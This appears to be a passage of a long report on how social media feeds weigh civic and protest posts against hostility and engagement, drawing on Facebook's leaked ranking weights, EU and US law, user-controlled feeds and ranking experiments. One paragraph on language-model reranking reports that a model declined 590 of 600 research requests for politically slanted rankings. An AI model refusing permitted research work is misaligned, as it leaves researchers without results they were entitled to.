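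The paper's model of reading, which assumes that a user has the same chance of stopping after each post, also matters for floors. Someone who sees five posts on average has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the 35th, so a protest post placed there would satisfy a floor even though almost nobody would see it. Before adding up the total, the platform should multiply each post's civic voice by the chance that the user will reach it.

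### A balance written into a prompt

Designers can also describe the balance they want in words and let a language model order the feed. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this with YouTube recommendations in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (June 2026). They gave a model summaries of ten videos a person had watched and asked it to rank 30 videos YouTube had recommended. They had 9,848 such cases from 97 Americans and used three models: GPT-4o-mini, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3.8, whose weights are public.

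One prompt contained only a request for videos that matched the person's interests. The other added a short paragraph with instructions to include different political viewpoints "whenever possible" but not to promote conspiratorial, extremist or misleading content. For people who had been watching right-leaning videos, the table shows the chance that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above one that was neither. Random order would give 0.50.

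| Model | YouTube's order | Interests only | Interests and social aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

A few sentences were enough to push such videos down with every model. The second prompt favored videos on the person's main topics less than the first prompt did, but more than YouTube's order did. The chance that a video on those topics ranked above one on other topics was 0.57 to 0.61 with the first prompt, 0.54 to 0.55 with the second, and 0.51 in YouTube's order. The request for different viewpoints had less effect. The top ten videos were more politically varied than with the first prompt, but not measurably more than in YouTube's order.

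It is less clear that the models pushed down the right videos. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label videos as conspiratorial or extreme, and human reviewers disagreed with about 38% of the labels it applied. The labeling instructions counted "extreme polarization" as a sign of extremism, which could easily cover a furious speech at a lawful rally. The study didn't report results for protest videos separately.

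Prompts can express conditions that a sum can't, such as variety among factual viewpoints only. But "whenever possible" has no weight that a platform could publish, and nobody can check how much of one value it gives up for another. If a user asks why a post fell in the ranking, the model can produce a reason, but nobody can recalculate the ranking from it. The same wording also produced very different balances, with scores from 0.24 to 0.43 depending on the model. A model may even refuse the task. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 590 of the researchers' 600 requests for rankings that favoured one political side.

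A platform can keep much of the flexibility by using the model to score each post and a formula to combine the scores. If it lets a model order the whole feed, ordinary software can still count the civic voice posts near the top and correct the order when there are fewer than the minimum.

### Posts dressed as protest

Any rule that rewards protest posts gives people a reason to imitate them. A furniture shop might write, "Enough is enough! Join Saturday's stand against overpriced sofas!" A careful rater would score this 0 for civic voice, but suppose a classifier scores it 1, along with 1 for calm and 0.6 for interest.

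With a floor of 1.0 on civic voice, the calmest slate is the photo, the recipe and the sofa advertisement, which together score 3.0 for calm. The advertisement meets the floor by itself, and the real march drops out. Maximizing the Nash product would give a slate of the advertisement, the report and the march, which includes the fake but also keeps the real protest.

Even when everyone is honest, a platform that maximizes calm will fill the places reserved by a floor with the mildest posts that qualify. For example, it will choose a polite petition for more flower beds over an angry call to march about a closed hospital. The platform can instead fill the reserved places with the most informative posts and use calm only to choose the rest of the slate.

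Other defences make imitation less effective. The platform can count near-identical posts once, so that a campaign can't meet the floor with copies, and limit how often one author's posts count. People from different political sides should regularly read a sample of the posts that counted towards the floor. The platform can also track how much calm the feed has to give up for a little more civic voice. In the sofa example, that amount drops to zero because the calmest slate now satisfies the floor without any help. A sudden fall could mean that people have started protesting more calmly, but a wave of fakes would have the same effect.

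## Who sets the weights

Both a plain sum and a floor require somebody to choose the numbers, and platforms now choose nearly all of them. Users, the public and lawmakers could each make some of these choices, and there is some evidence of how well each would do it.

### Facebook's points for conversation

In January 2018 Facebook reorganized its feed around "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, described the point system from internal documents. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted these points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

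Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would strengthen relationships and improve people's well-being. The documents show a second motive: users were commenting and posting less, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. The formula worked by that standard. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests.

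However, the formula gave hostile arguments as many points as friendly conversations. One BuzzFeed post about things white people say drew 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all those comments had counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes. Facebook's researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

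Political parties adapted their posts to the new formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led the party to raise its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own attacks, but the researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions are older than the platform, which is true but doesn't explain why parties changed their posts after 2018.

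In spring 2020 Facebook stopped ranking civic and health posts higher for the comments and shares it expected them to get as users reshared them, because early tests had shown that the change reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such fixes, then proposed extending the change to all posts. According to her memo, Zuckerberg would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, or meaningful social interactions, was a metric Facebook had introduced as a proxy for well-being.

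An undated internal Facebook plan gives a practical reason for including all posts. The classifier meant to identify civic content missed much of it in many countries the company considered at risk.

### The weight on anger

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, used the same leaked documents to trace several changes Facebook made to the weight of the "angry" reaction. To see how such changes could affect a protest post, suppose that out of every thousand viewers, 150 would like the dog photograph, while 10 would like the hospital complaint and 40 would mark it "angry". Nothing else counts in this example.

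| Date | Weight of "angry" | Dog photograph | Hospital complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 150 | 210 |
| 2018 | 4 | 150 | 170 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 150 | 70 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 150 | 10 |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff disagreed about what to do. One pointed out that posts that anger people might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. Managers also hesitated to weight emotions differently, and they kept all the reactions equal for more than a year.

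When the weight finally reached zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change. This is good evidence that a platform can sometimes correct a weight without losing users.

The libertarian magazine Reason objected that some posts should make people angry, such as videos of police abusing innocent citizens or news of a government crushing protests. It also noted that "love" had the same weight as "angry" and that people used it far more. In one week people clicked "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times, so "angry" added about a twenty-fifth as many points. But these totals don't show that the points from "angry" went disproportionately to bad posts.

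Giving angry reactions a weight of zero removes a bonus without adding a penalty, which fits the modest rule that a platform shouldn't rank a post lower merely because its author is angry. It still makes protest less visible, because people who mark the hospital complaint "angry" are mostly angry about the hospital, and their support no longer lifts the post. In April 2019, Facebook also introduced a penalty for posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions. The hospital complaint, with 40 angry reactions to 10 likes, would be an obvious target, though Merrill and Oremus couldn't tell from the documents where Facebook used the penalty.

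### Posts that are "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that they were more likely to rate widely seen posts as bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these ratings and ranked the posts with the worst predicted ratings lower. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that the change reduced objectionable content but that people also opened Facebook less often.

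Bernstein and colleagues cite this as a case where Facebook abandoned a societal value because it reduced use. But according to the original report, the team tried again with a weaker penalty on a larger set of posts, found no loss of visits or time spent, and got approval. Users kept some of the benefit, but how much depended on the number of visits.

Political risk affected other decisions. Facebook had a classifier for "hate bait", posts that stay within the rules but attract many hateful comments. Two people familiar with the discussions told Roose and colleagues that the policy team limited it to groups because on public pages it would have mainly affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, denied this. He said using the classifier on pages could penalize publishers for their followers' comments, or let opponents reduce a page's reach by posting abuse on it. A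 protest page, for example, would be vulnerable to this tactic.

Zuckerberg could also change weights quickly when he wanted to. A few days after the 2020 US election, he agreed to give more weight to a secret score for the quality of news publishers. CNN and NPR became more visible, and partisan pages on both the right and the left became less visible. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, but Rosen said the change had always been temporary.

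### Turning politics down and up again

In February 2021 Facebook began testing a feed with less political content in four countries, and it extended the policy worldwide by July 2022. Zuckerberg said users had asked for this. The company had also faced criticism because people had used Facebook to organize the protests that led to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

The main method was to give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Since angry reactions already had zero weight, the hospital complaint's ranking would have depended much more on likes, which people rarely give to bad news.

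In 2024 Meta's Instagram and Threads stopped recommending political posts from accounts that a user didn't follow. These recommendations were off by default, but users could switch them back on, according to The Conversation's *Instagram and Threads are limiting political content*. Facebook added a setting for political content that September, according to Meta's *Political Content in Feeds* (2021, updated since). Meta reversed this policy in January 2025. According to its *Our Approach to Political Content*, the company now promises to treat politics more like other subjects and again allows recommendations of political posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow.

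*A Pretty Blunt Approach* (Giglietto, 2026) measured the effect on Italian politicians. Among members of parliament who served throughout the period, views per Facebook post fell 72%, from about 53,000 to 15,000. After the reversal, views recovered to only 65% of their earlier level. Accounts that the study classes as extremist lost a little reach per post but posted so much more that their total reach grew. Because the penalty applied to each post, it had the least effect on the total reach of accounts willing to post much more.

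News organizations lost about as much. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) analysed 5.2 million posts by 40 American news outlets in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*. Reactions to these posts fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the outlets didn't post less. Over the same years, reactions to 21 pages unrelated to news, such as those of Walmart and the National Football League, rose by 78%, so a general decline of Facebook can't explain the loss. Low-quality outlets lost the most, which Meta could count as a success. They also gained the most from the reversal, though the data cover only its first few weeks.

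The evidence on activists is much thinner. Fortune (2024) reported on five large progressive Instagram accounts that posted about voting, reproductive rights and marginalized groups. Their average reach per post fell by an estimated 65% over ten weeks. Five accounts from one political side can't show how activists in general fared, or whether conservative accounts lost as much reach.

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), by contrast, found that the February 2021 change reduced the number of political posts by only about 0.4% to 0.6% and left their share of all posts the same. But the tests only began that month, and Giglietto found the first large drop in Italy in the autumn of 2021, so an estimate centred on February would probably miss most of the policy's effect.

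Meta's policy treated furious insults, calm reports and calls to march as a single category, politics, so it could reduce hostility only by reducing all other political content too. Ranking can also shift political opinions in one direction even when a platform has no policy on politics. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching people to the algorithmic feed made their political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found no such effect, so the result may be specific to X, but it is a reason not to leave the weights entirely to a platform's owner.

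### What companies learned from asking people

Some platforms have tried to let users' opinions influence the weights. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. Much of the evidence is private, so some findings are based on what participants said, but the paper adds public sources where possible.

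Companies often give weight to the quality of posts, which can reduce user activity at first but increase it later. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the same pattern when it ranked trashy and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but recovered and rose above that of the comparison group within three months.

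Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks. That is too short to tell whether Facebook's stronger penalty on posts that were bad for the world would have looked better after two years or continued to reduce visits.

Writers with long experience of large platforms argue in Lawfare that companies don't rank for engagement alone, and these examples support that claim. But companies kept quality terms in their rankings partly because those terms eventually brought users back. They don't have that reason to keep a term for a value that mostly benefits people other than the user.

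Platforms most commonly ask users through surveys about single posts. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used them, though the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies technology policy, says they are far from pervasive. Since only a few users answer, the platform trains a model to predict what everyone else would say. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content using predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

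The predictions of users' answers are weak. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of 0.2 with the actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. The wording of the question also matters, since people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Users appeared to be setting the weight in that case, but the company had influenced it by choosing a question whose answers it could predict.

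Many surveys also ask only about the individual's experience. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a daily survey that asks some viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matched their interests. These ratings probably measure interest better than watch time does, but they give no weight to anyone except the viewer.

### Letting users choose

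The case for giving users control starts from the gap between their values and what their feeds show them. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Each user filled in a questionnaire on Schwartz's 19 values and installed a browser extension that collected both the feed of posts from accounts they followed and the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects.

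The posts from followed accounts reflected people's stated values. But the more a post clashed with those values, the more likely the algorithm was to amplify it. The researchers think this happened because people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, though they mostly liked and reposted ones that agreed with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of their interactions, yet seemed to have a large influence on what X showed them next. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

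The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely agreed with the diagnosis. He said in a response quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to provoke. He added that X had since given replies to friends a "15x boost" and that this had cut ragebait roughly tenfold, but he gave no data for the drop. In X's published weights, a reply between mutual followers counts 15 points more than other replies, so he may have meant 15 extra points.

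To set the weights, users need to know what they want. Sliders for Schwartz's values and libraries such as Alexandria give them a list to choose from. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model to interview users. They argue that people who describe a feed in their own words forget most of the decisions it involves. Someone might ask for "important local news" without considering whether that includes a neighbour's furious post about the hospital.

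The interviewer asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, then which qualities make a post useful or unwelcome. It suggests examples and raises cases the user hasn't mentioned. Another model then uses the resulting description to select and rank posts from the social network Bluesky.

The researchers tested this on 400 people. Everyone first wrote a description unaided. Half then had the interview, while the other half received similar instructions and revised their description alone. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed to the one from their first description, 23% were neutral and 29% preferred the old one. Among people who revised alone, preferences split about evenly, so the interview questions helped beyond giving people a second attempt. Even so, more than half of those interviewed didn't prefer the new feed, and the comparison gives little evidence about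 whether anyone would keep using it.

Most users may never set their own weights. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, only a few percent of users touch any ranking control apart from following accounts. When Meta let people hide the number of likes, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. The default made a large difference, although 65% of people did change a setting they disliked. People are much less likely to change a setting they don't notice, such as a weight on civic voice, so whoever chooses the default still chooses the weights for most users.

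Users who do choose the weights may also choose to see less protest. In a 2022 Twitter experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people's interest in seeing more posts like those in their timeline was 0.18 standard deviations lower for political posts than for others. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that Twitter's ranking amplified hostile posts about the other side that made people feel worse. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility but risked reinforcing echo chambers. Epstein has the same worry about feeds based on personal values, and told 404 Media that one where everything matches the user's own values is a "very scary and dark reality".

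*Making Media Pluralism Work in the Age of Algorithms* (Reviglio, 2025) distinguishes between a choice of many algorithms and exposure to many points of view. A market of feeds could provide the first without the second, because people who don't know what they are missing have no reason to look for it. The residents least affected by the hospital closure would be the least likely to ask for news of it. User control therefore works well for values such as humour, where the user bears nearly all the consequences, but less well for values that serve people other than the user.

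### Letting the public decide

From 2009, Facebook let users vote on some changes to its governing documents, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted on a proposal to abolish these votes, and 88% opposed it. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result required some 300 million votes, and the company adopted the proposal. The vote concerned general policies, but a poll on ranking weights would be unlikely to attract more people.

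A citizens' assembly avoids the problem of turnout by inviting a small group that resembles the population, giving its members information and time to discuss it, and asking for recommendations. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought more than 6,000 people from 32 countries together online to discuss bullying in virtual reality, which showed that a platform can organize deliberation on a large scale. But Meta chose the subject and didn't have to follow the advice, and the participants weren't setting the weights of a feed.

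412 Food Rescue, a small Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food, went further by having donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff together design the formula for choosing which organization gets each donation. The formula has to weigh short journeys against greater need. *WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes the process. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, and software used their answers to model each person's priorities. For each donation, the models ranked the recipients and the software combined the rankings in a vote. The researchers found that this made the process fairer and improved the distribution of the food.

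A platform could do much the same by asking a politically mixed panel to compare pairs of slates. People find it easier to choose the better of two slates than to decide whether civic voice deserves a weight of 0.05. But the charity's participants knew its work well and could all benefit from doing it better. Members of a panel on political posts would disagree about the purpose of the feed, and campaigners would have good reason to try to influence them.

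A panel could also choose weights that keep protest low in the feed. In the example with three small penalties, the hospital complaint scored 0.12 without credit for civic voice, and the dog photograph scored 0.15. If 60 members of a panel of 100 want a weight of 0 on civic voice and the other 40 want 0.05, the median is 0 and the complaint stays at 0.12. Using the average weight of 0.02 raises the complaint to 0.14, which is still below the photograph.

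Bernstein and colleagues propose combining democratic participation with a "bill of rights", though they don't say what it would contain. One possible article would forbid any majority from setting the weight of civic voice to zero. A guaranteed weight of 0.04 would raise the complaint's score to 0.16 and return it to the top of the ranking. But the majority could counteract this by doubling the three penalties, which would reduce the score to 0.10. A guaranteed weight therefore protects very little, and guaranteeing a minimum amount of civic voice in each slate would be safer.

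Such a right should bind the platform and the panel but not the individual. Someone who is grieving or exhausted can avoid politics for a month without changing anyone else's feed, whereas a platform that makes this choice for everyone by default removes the audience that protesters are trying to reach.

### What the law requires and forbids

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platforms set the weights but regulates how they choose and explain them. Online platforms must state in plain language the main parameters of their recommendation systems and the reasons for their relative importance. They don't have to publish the weights themselves, so a platform could truthfully say that it considers "the quality of conversation" without revealing that one comment counts as much as 30 likes.

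Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like. The usual choice is a chronological feed, which avoids a hidden penalty on protest but may also lose the benefit of quality scores. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

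Defaults also matter. In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram easier for Dutch users to find, and to stop switching people back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app. The order left the profiled feed as the default. Meta said it would appeal.

The largest platforms must also assess at least once a year whether their systems threaten freedom of expression, media pluralism, civic debate or elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find. These duties can conflict. For example, moving hostile posts down to protect civic debate may restrict expression. Reviglio finds some basis in the DSA for promoting diversity but says it is unclear what that would require in practice.

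Much also depends on what companies report. Giglietto found no mention in Meta's post-election DSA reports of its reduction of political content, although the change had cut the reach of Italian politicians by nearly three quarters. But he could measure the fall because Meta gave researchers access to data on views through a library that the DSA had encouraged.

American law mainly limits what governments can demand. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or rank posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back, saying the lower courts had not considered the full range of services the laws might cover. But the majority explained that a platform engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it compiles a feed according to its own standards. A state can't override those choices to achieve what it considers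 a better balance of views.

This answers part of a question that Bernstein and colleagues left open in 2023. If an American state required Facebook to give civic voice a weight of 0.05, or to adopt weights set by a state-appointed panel, the state would probably lose in court. Facebook could voluntarily adopt the same weights or appoint a panel of its own, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies.

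The majority expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the platform's own standards. A feed that deliberately balances hostility, accuracy and civic voice may therefore have a stronger claim to protection than one that only predicts clicks. This gives a company that wants to keep regulators away from its ranking some reason to state publicly which values it has chosen.

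## Testing a feed that weighs several values

Designers can calculate which posts a set of weights will raise, but they need an experiment to learn how people will feel or act after months of using the feed. The experiment has to measure every value the designers care about, since a gain in one may come with a loss in another. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, probably the broadest such experiment so far, Stray and colleagues measured how five alternative feeds affected ten main outcomes.

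### Five feeds over six months

The researchers held a competition for ranking methods that might improve relations between political groups, then tested three of the entries and two methods of their own. Participants installed a browser extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025, which included the US presidential election. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. Each alternative feed had about 1,400 users, and a control group twice that size kept the platforms' own ranking.

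| Feed | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that scored high on six attributes, such as compassion, reasoning and personal stories |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also subtracted nine negative attributes, such as insults, stereotyping and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that mostly defied party stereotypes |
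| Diverse Approval | Replaced all posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied leanings, up to 15% of the feed |

The researchers surveyed participants when they joined, in the week before the election, and in the week before the January inauguration. They planned from the start to combine the five feeds for comparison with the control group, which makes small effects easier to detect. The table gives the combined results for the survey outcomes in standard deviations, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

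| Outcome | Average change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Quality of experience on the platforms | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Trust in other people | +0.062 | 0.005 to 0.119 |
| Well-being | −0.003 | −0.040 to 0.034 |
| Empathy with the other party | +0.012 | −0.043 to 0.067 |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 | −0.015 to 0.055 |
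| Belief that the other party supports violence | +0.018 | −0.035 to 0.071 |
| Knowledge of the news | −0.024 | −0.114 to 0.066 |

Only the first three changes are statistically significant. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average rise of 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, so the drop equals about two and a half years of that rise. The thermometer result alone falls just short of the usual standard of significance, but the full index, which also measures how comfortable people are having friends in each party, meets it. About half of the change seems to have come from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which is probably not what most advocates of friendlier feeds want.

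The measure of experience covers meaningful connections, useful learning, upsetting experiences and posts that seem bad for the world. It got slightly worse, and the statistical evidence for this decline is stronger than for the fall in polarization.

Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day (roughly 7%) and time on Reddit by 0.20 (roughly 11%), while time on X rose by 0.32 (roughly 11%). The percentages are this large because participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site on their computers. Stafford points out in *Another algorithm is possible* that use fell on two of the three platforms, although the paper's title refers to less polarization "without sacrificing engagement". He speculates that X had made its feed so provocative that participants found a different one a respite.

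The combined figures for time may describe only part of the experiment. They match the figures for the two bridging feeds alone to within about 0.001 of a minute on every platform, although Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute. The statistical model compares people who joined and started on the same dates. The three competition feeds started about a month after the bridging feeds, so there were probably very few control users to compare with their users. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X.

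In the next table, a dagger marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Feed | Polarization | Experience | Minutes a day on Facebook | On X | On Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
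| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five feeds moved polarization in the same direction, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that the study had too little statistical power to tell the feeds apart, so the table can't show which method is best.

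### Where the protest posts went

Two of the feeds would have removed the hospital complaint whatever its tone. Diverse Approval replaced every civic post it recognized with others. From mid-November, the replacements also had to interest a national audience, which a post about one town's hospital would probably not do. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of each feed. Its replacements had to pass filters against outrage-bait and gloomy framing, and Facebook posts also had to pass a filter against event announcements, so a furious call to Thursday's march could have failed all three there.

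Neither feed significantly reduced polarization. The experiment therefore gives a platform little reason to think that clearing out political posts is worth the loss.

Stray and colleagues measured no outcome that would have shown that loss. They didn't ask whether people voted, marched, signed a petition or contacted an official. Their closest measure was a question inside the feed about interest in the political campaigns, which showed no significant effect across 1,614 answers. They also didn't report how many protest posts people saw, but they recorded all 196 million items in participants' feeds, so someone could still count those posts. They plan to report the number of political posts in a companion study.

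### The price of sparing outrage

Comparing the two bridging feeds comes closest to testing the effect of not demoting outrage. Both feeds rewarded the same six attributes, but only the one that also penalized negative attributes significantly reduced polarization. Stray and colleagues suggest that ranking some content lower may be important for a measurable effect.

However, two equally effective feeds can easily produce one significant result and one insignificant result. The two estimates differ by 0.027 standard deviations. Assuming they are independent, which slightly overstates the uncertainty, the true difference could plausibly range from 0.08 in favour of the feed with penalties to 0.02 in favour of the one without.

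Even a clear difference wouldn't isolate outrage, because the second feed subtracted nine attributes at once:

| Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|
| Each of the six bridging attributes | +1/6 |
| Fearmongering, stereotyping | −1/6 each |
| Toxicity, insult, identity attack, threat | −1/8 each |
| Moral outrage, alienation, scapegoating | −1/18 each |

The last three have small weights because their scores were so strongly correlated that the researchers averaged them. A post that scores 0.9 for moral outrage therefore loses 0.05 points, compared with the 0.23 it would lose if the formula had just four equally weighted negative attributes.

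The angry hospital post mentions the neighbour's death, so it might score 0.6 as a personal story and gain 0.10, which would more than offset the penalty for outrage. But the classifiers might also give it 0.5 for scapegoating, because it blames a party, and 0.5 for fearmongering, because of the death. The post would then lose another 0.11 and end up below zero. A designer who wants to protect such a post has to check all the penalties, not just the one for outrage.

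Suppose the nine penalties together reduce polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, and each contributes in proportion to its weight. Sparing outrage would then lose one eighteenth of that reduction, or 0.0015 standard deviations, which is too little to notice. The loss could be much larger if outrage is more common or more divisive than the other attributes.

A direct test would add a third feed, identical to the second but with a weight of zero on outrage. For a good chance of detecting a difference of even 0.027, each group would need about seven times as many people, or nearly 10,000. Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to recruit their entire sample, so only a platform could realistically measure the effect of outrage alone.

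Add News reduced polarization by about as much as the feed with nine penalties, without removing posts or scoring them for anger, so a platform may not need the penalty. But participants who had Add News reported worse experiences and didn't know significantly more about the news.

### When hiding abuse makes people lonelier

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found that a feed without abuse was worse for its readers, contrary to what most people would expect. Their browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if Perspective predicted that more than a third of people would call them toxic. For half of the treated participants, it also hid posts with a very high score for alienation. In the control group, some people's feeds stayed the same and others lost a similar number of posts at random.

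The filter cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75% to 0.05%. After six weeks, symptoms of anxiety and depression were 0.15 standard deviations higher among people with the filter. The filter also raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale by 12 percentage points, in a sample where 31% had symptoms that severe at the start. Hiding posts at random had no such effect, so the harm came from losing the posts the filter targeted, not from seeing fewer posts.

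Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, although only the second of two waves of participants reported their loneliness both before and after the six weeks. The researchers think toxic posts also tell people what their friends and allies are discussing. On Facebook, 48% of the toxic political posts favoured the user's own party, 11% favoured the other party and the rest were unclear. The effect on mental health was 0.19 standard deviations for Democrats and 0.16 for Republicans, but only 0.03 for independents.

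The filter therefore mostly hid posts by people on the user's own side. The researchers suggest that some of these posts came from people fighting for causes the user cared about, and that losing them made users feel more alone in their views. They didn't count protest posts separately, but a rudeness filter that also hid some protest posts would produce this pattern.

This study's results call for caution. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 are in the main analysis, though dropping out was unrelated to the filter. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which shared several researchers with this study, found no effect on well-being, even with the feed that moved toxic posts down. Perhaps moving a post does less harm than hiding it, because people can still scroll to it. The Challenge also measured well-being differently, by asking how often people felt cheerful or rested instead of asking about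 clinical symptoms. Until a trial compares hiding posts with moving them down, any test of a hostility penalty should measure anxiety, depression and loneliness.

### Wanted, agreed and accurate

Milli and colleagues found a different trade-off by building a feed that nobody used. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants rated every post and said whether they wanted to see more like it. The researchers then built a third feed from the posts each person said they valued most.

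Milli and colleagues estimated that Twitter's selection contained more anger than the latest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other side, by 0.24. The feed of posts that users wanted reduced both, but may also have reduced variety.

This comparison was exploratory and can't show how using such a feed for months would affect people. Its great advantage is its low cost, because once people have rated a set of posts, a team can try hundreds of weightings on the same ratings and take only the most promising into a live trial.

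Agreement and accuracy also may not increase together. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) compared five ways of choosing posts. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, first voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 then stated their beliefs, read three posts and stated their beliefs again.

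People who saw the posts that their own political side had approved ended up with the most polarized and least accurate beliefs. They also rated those posts as more insightful. Posts that both sides had approved brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics. A fifth method chose posts expected to make the group's judgements more accurate, and it partly succeeded, particularly on questions with a checkable answer. Neither of these last two methods was consistently best, and the effects varied a great deal by topic (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, 2026).

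A team that measured only agreement would have chosen bridging without learning whether people were agreeing on something false. The feed that misled people most also satisfied them most, so a team would have chosen it if satisfaction were the only measure. The slightly worse experience in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge is a real drawback, but it doesn't prove that the feeds were worse for people, because a feed can satisfy people more while misleading them.

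### Checks before anyone sees the feed

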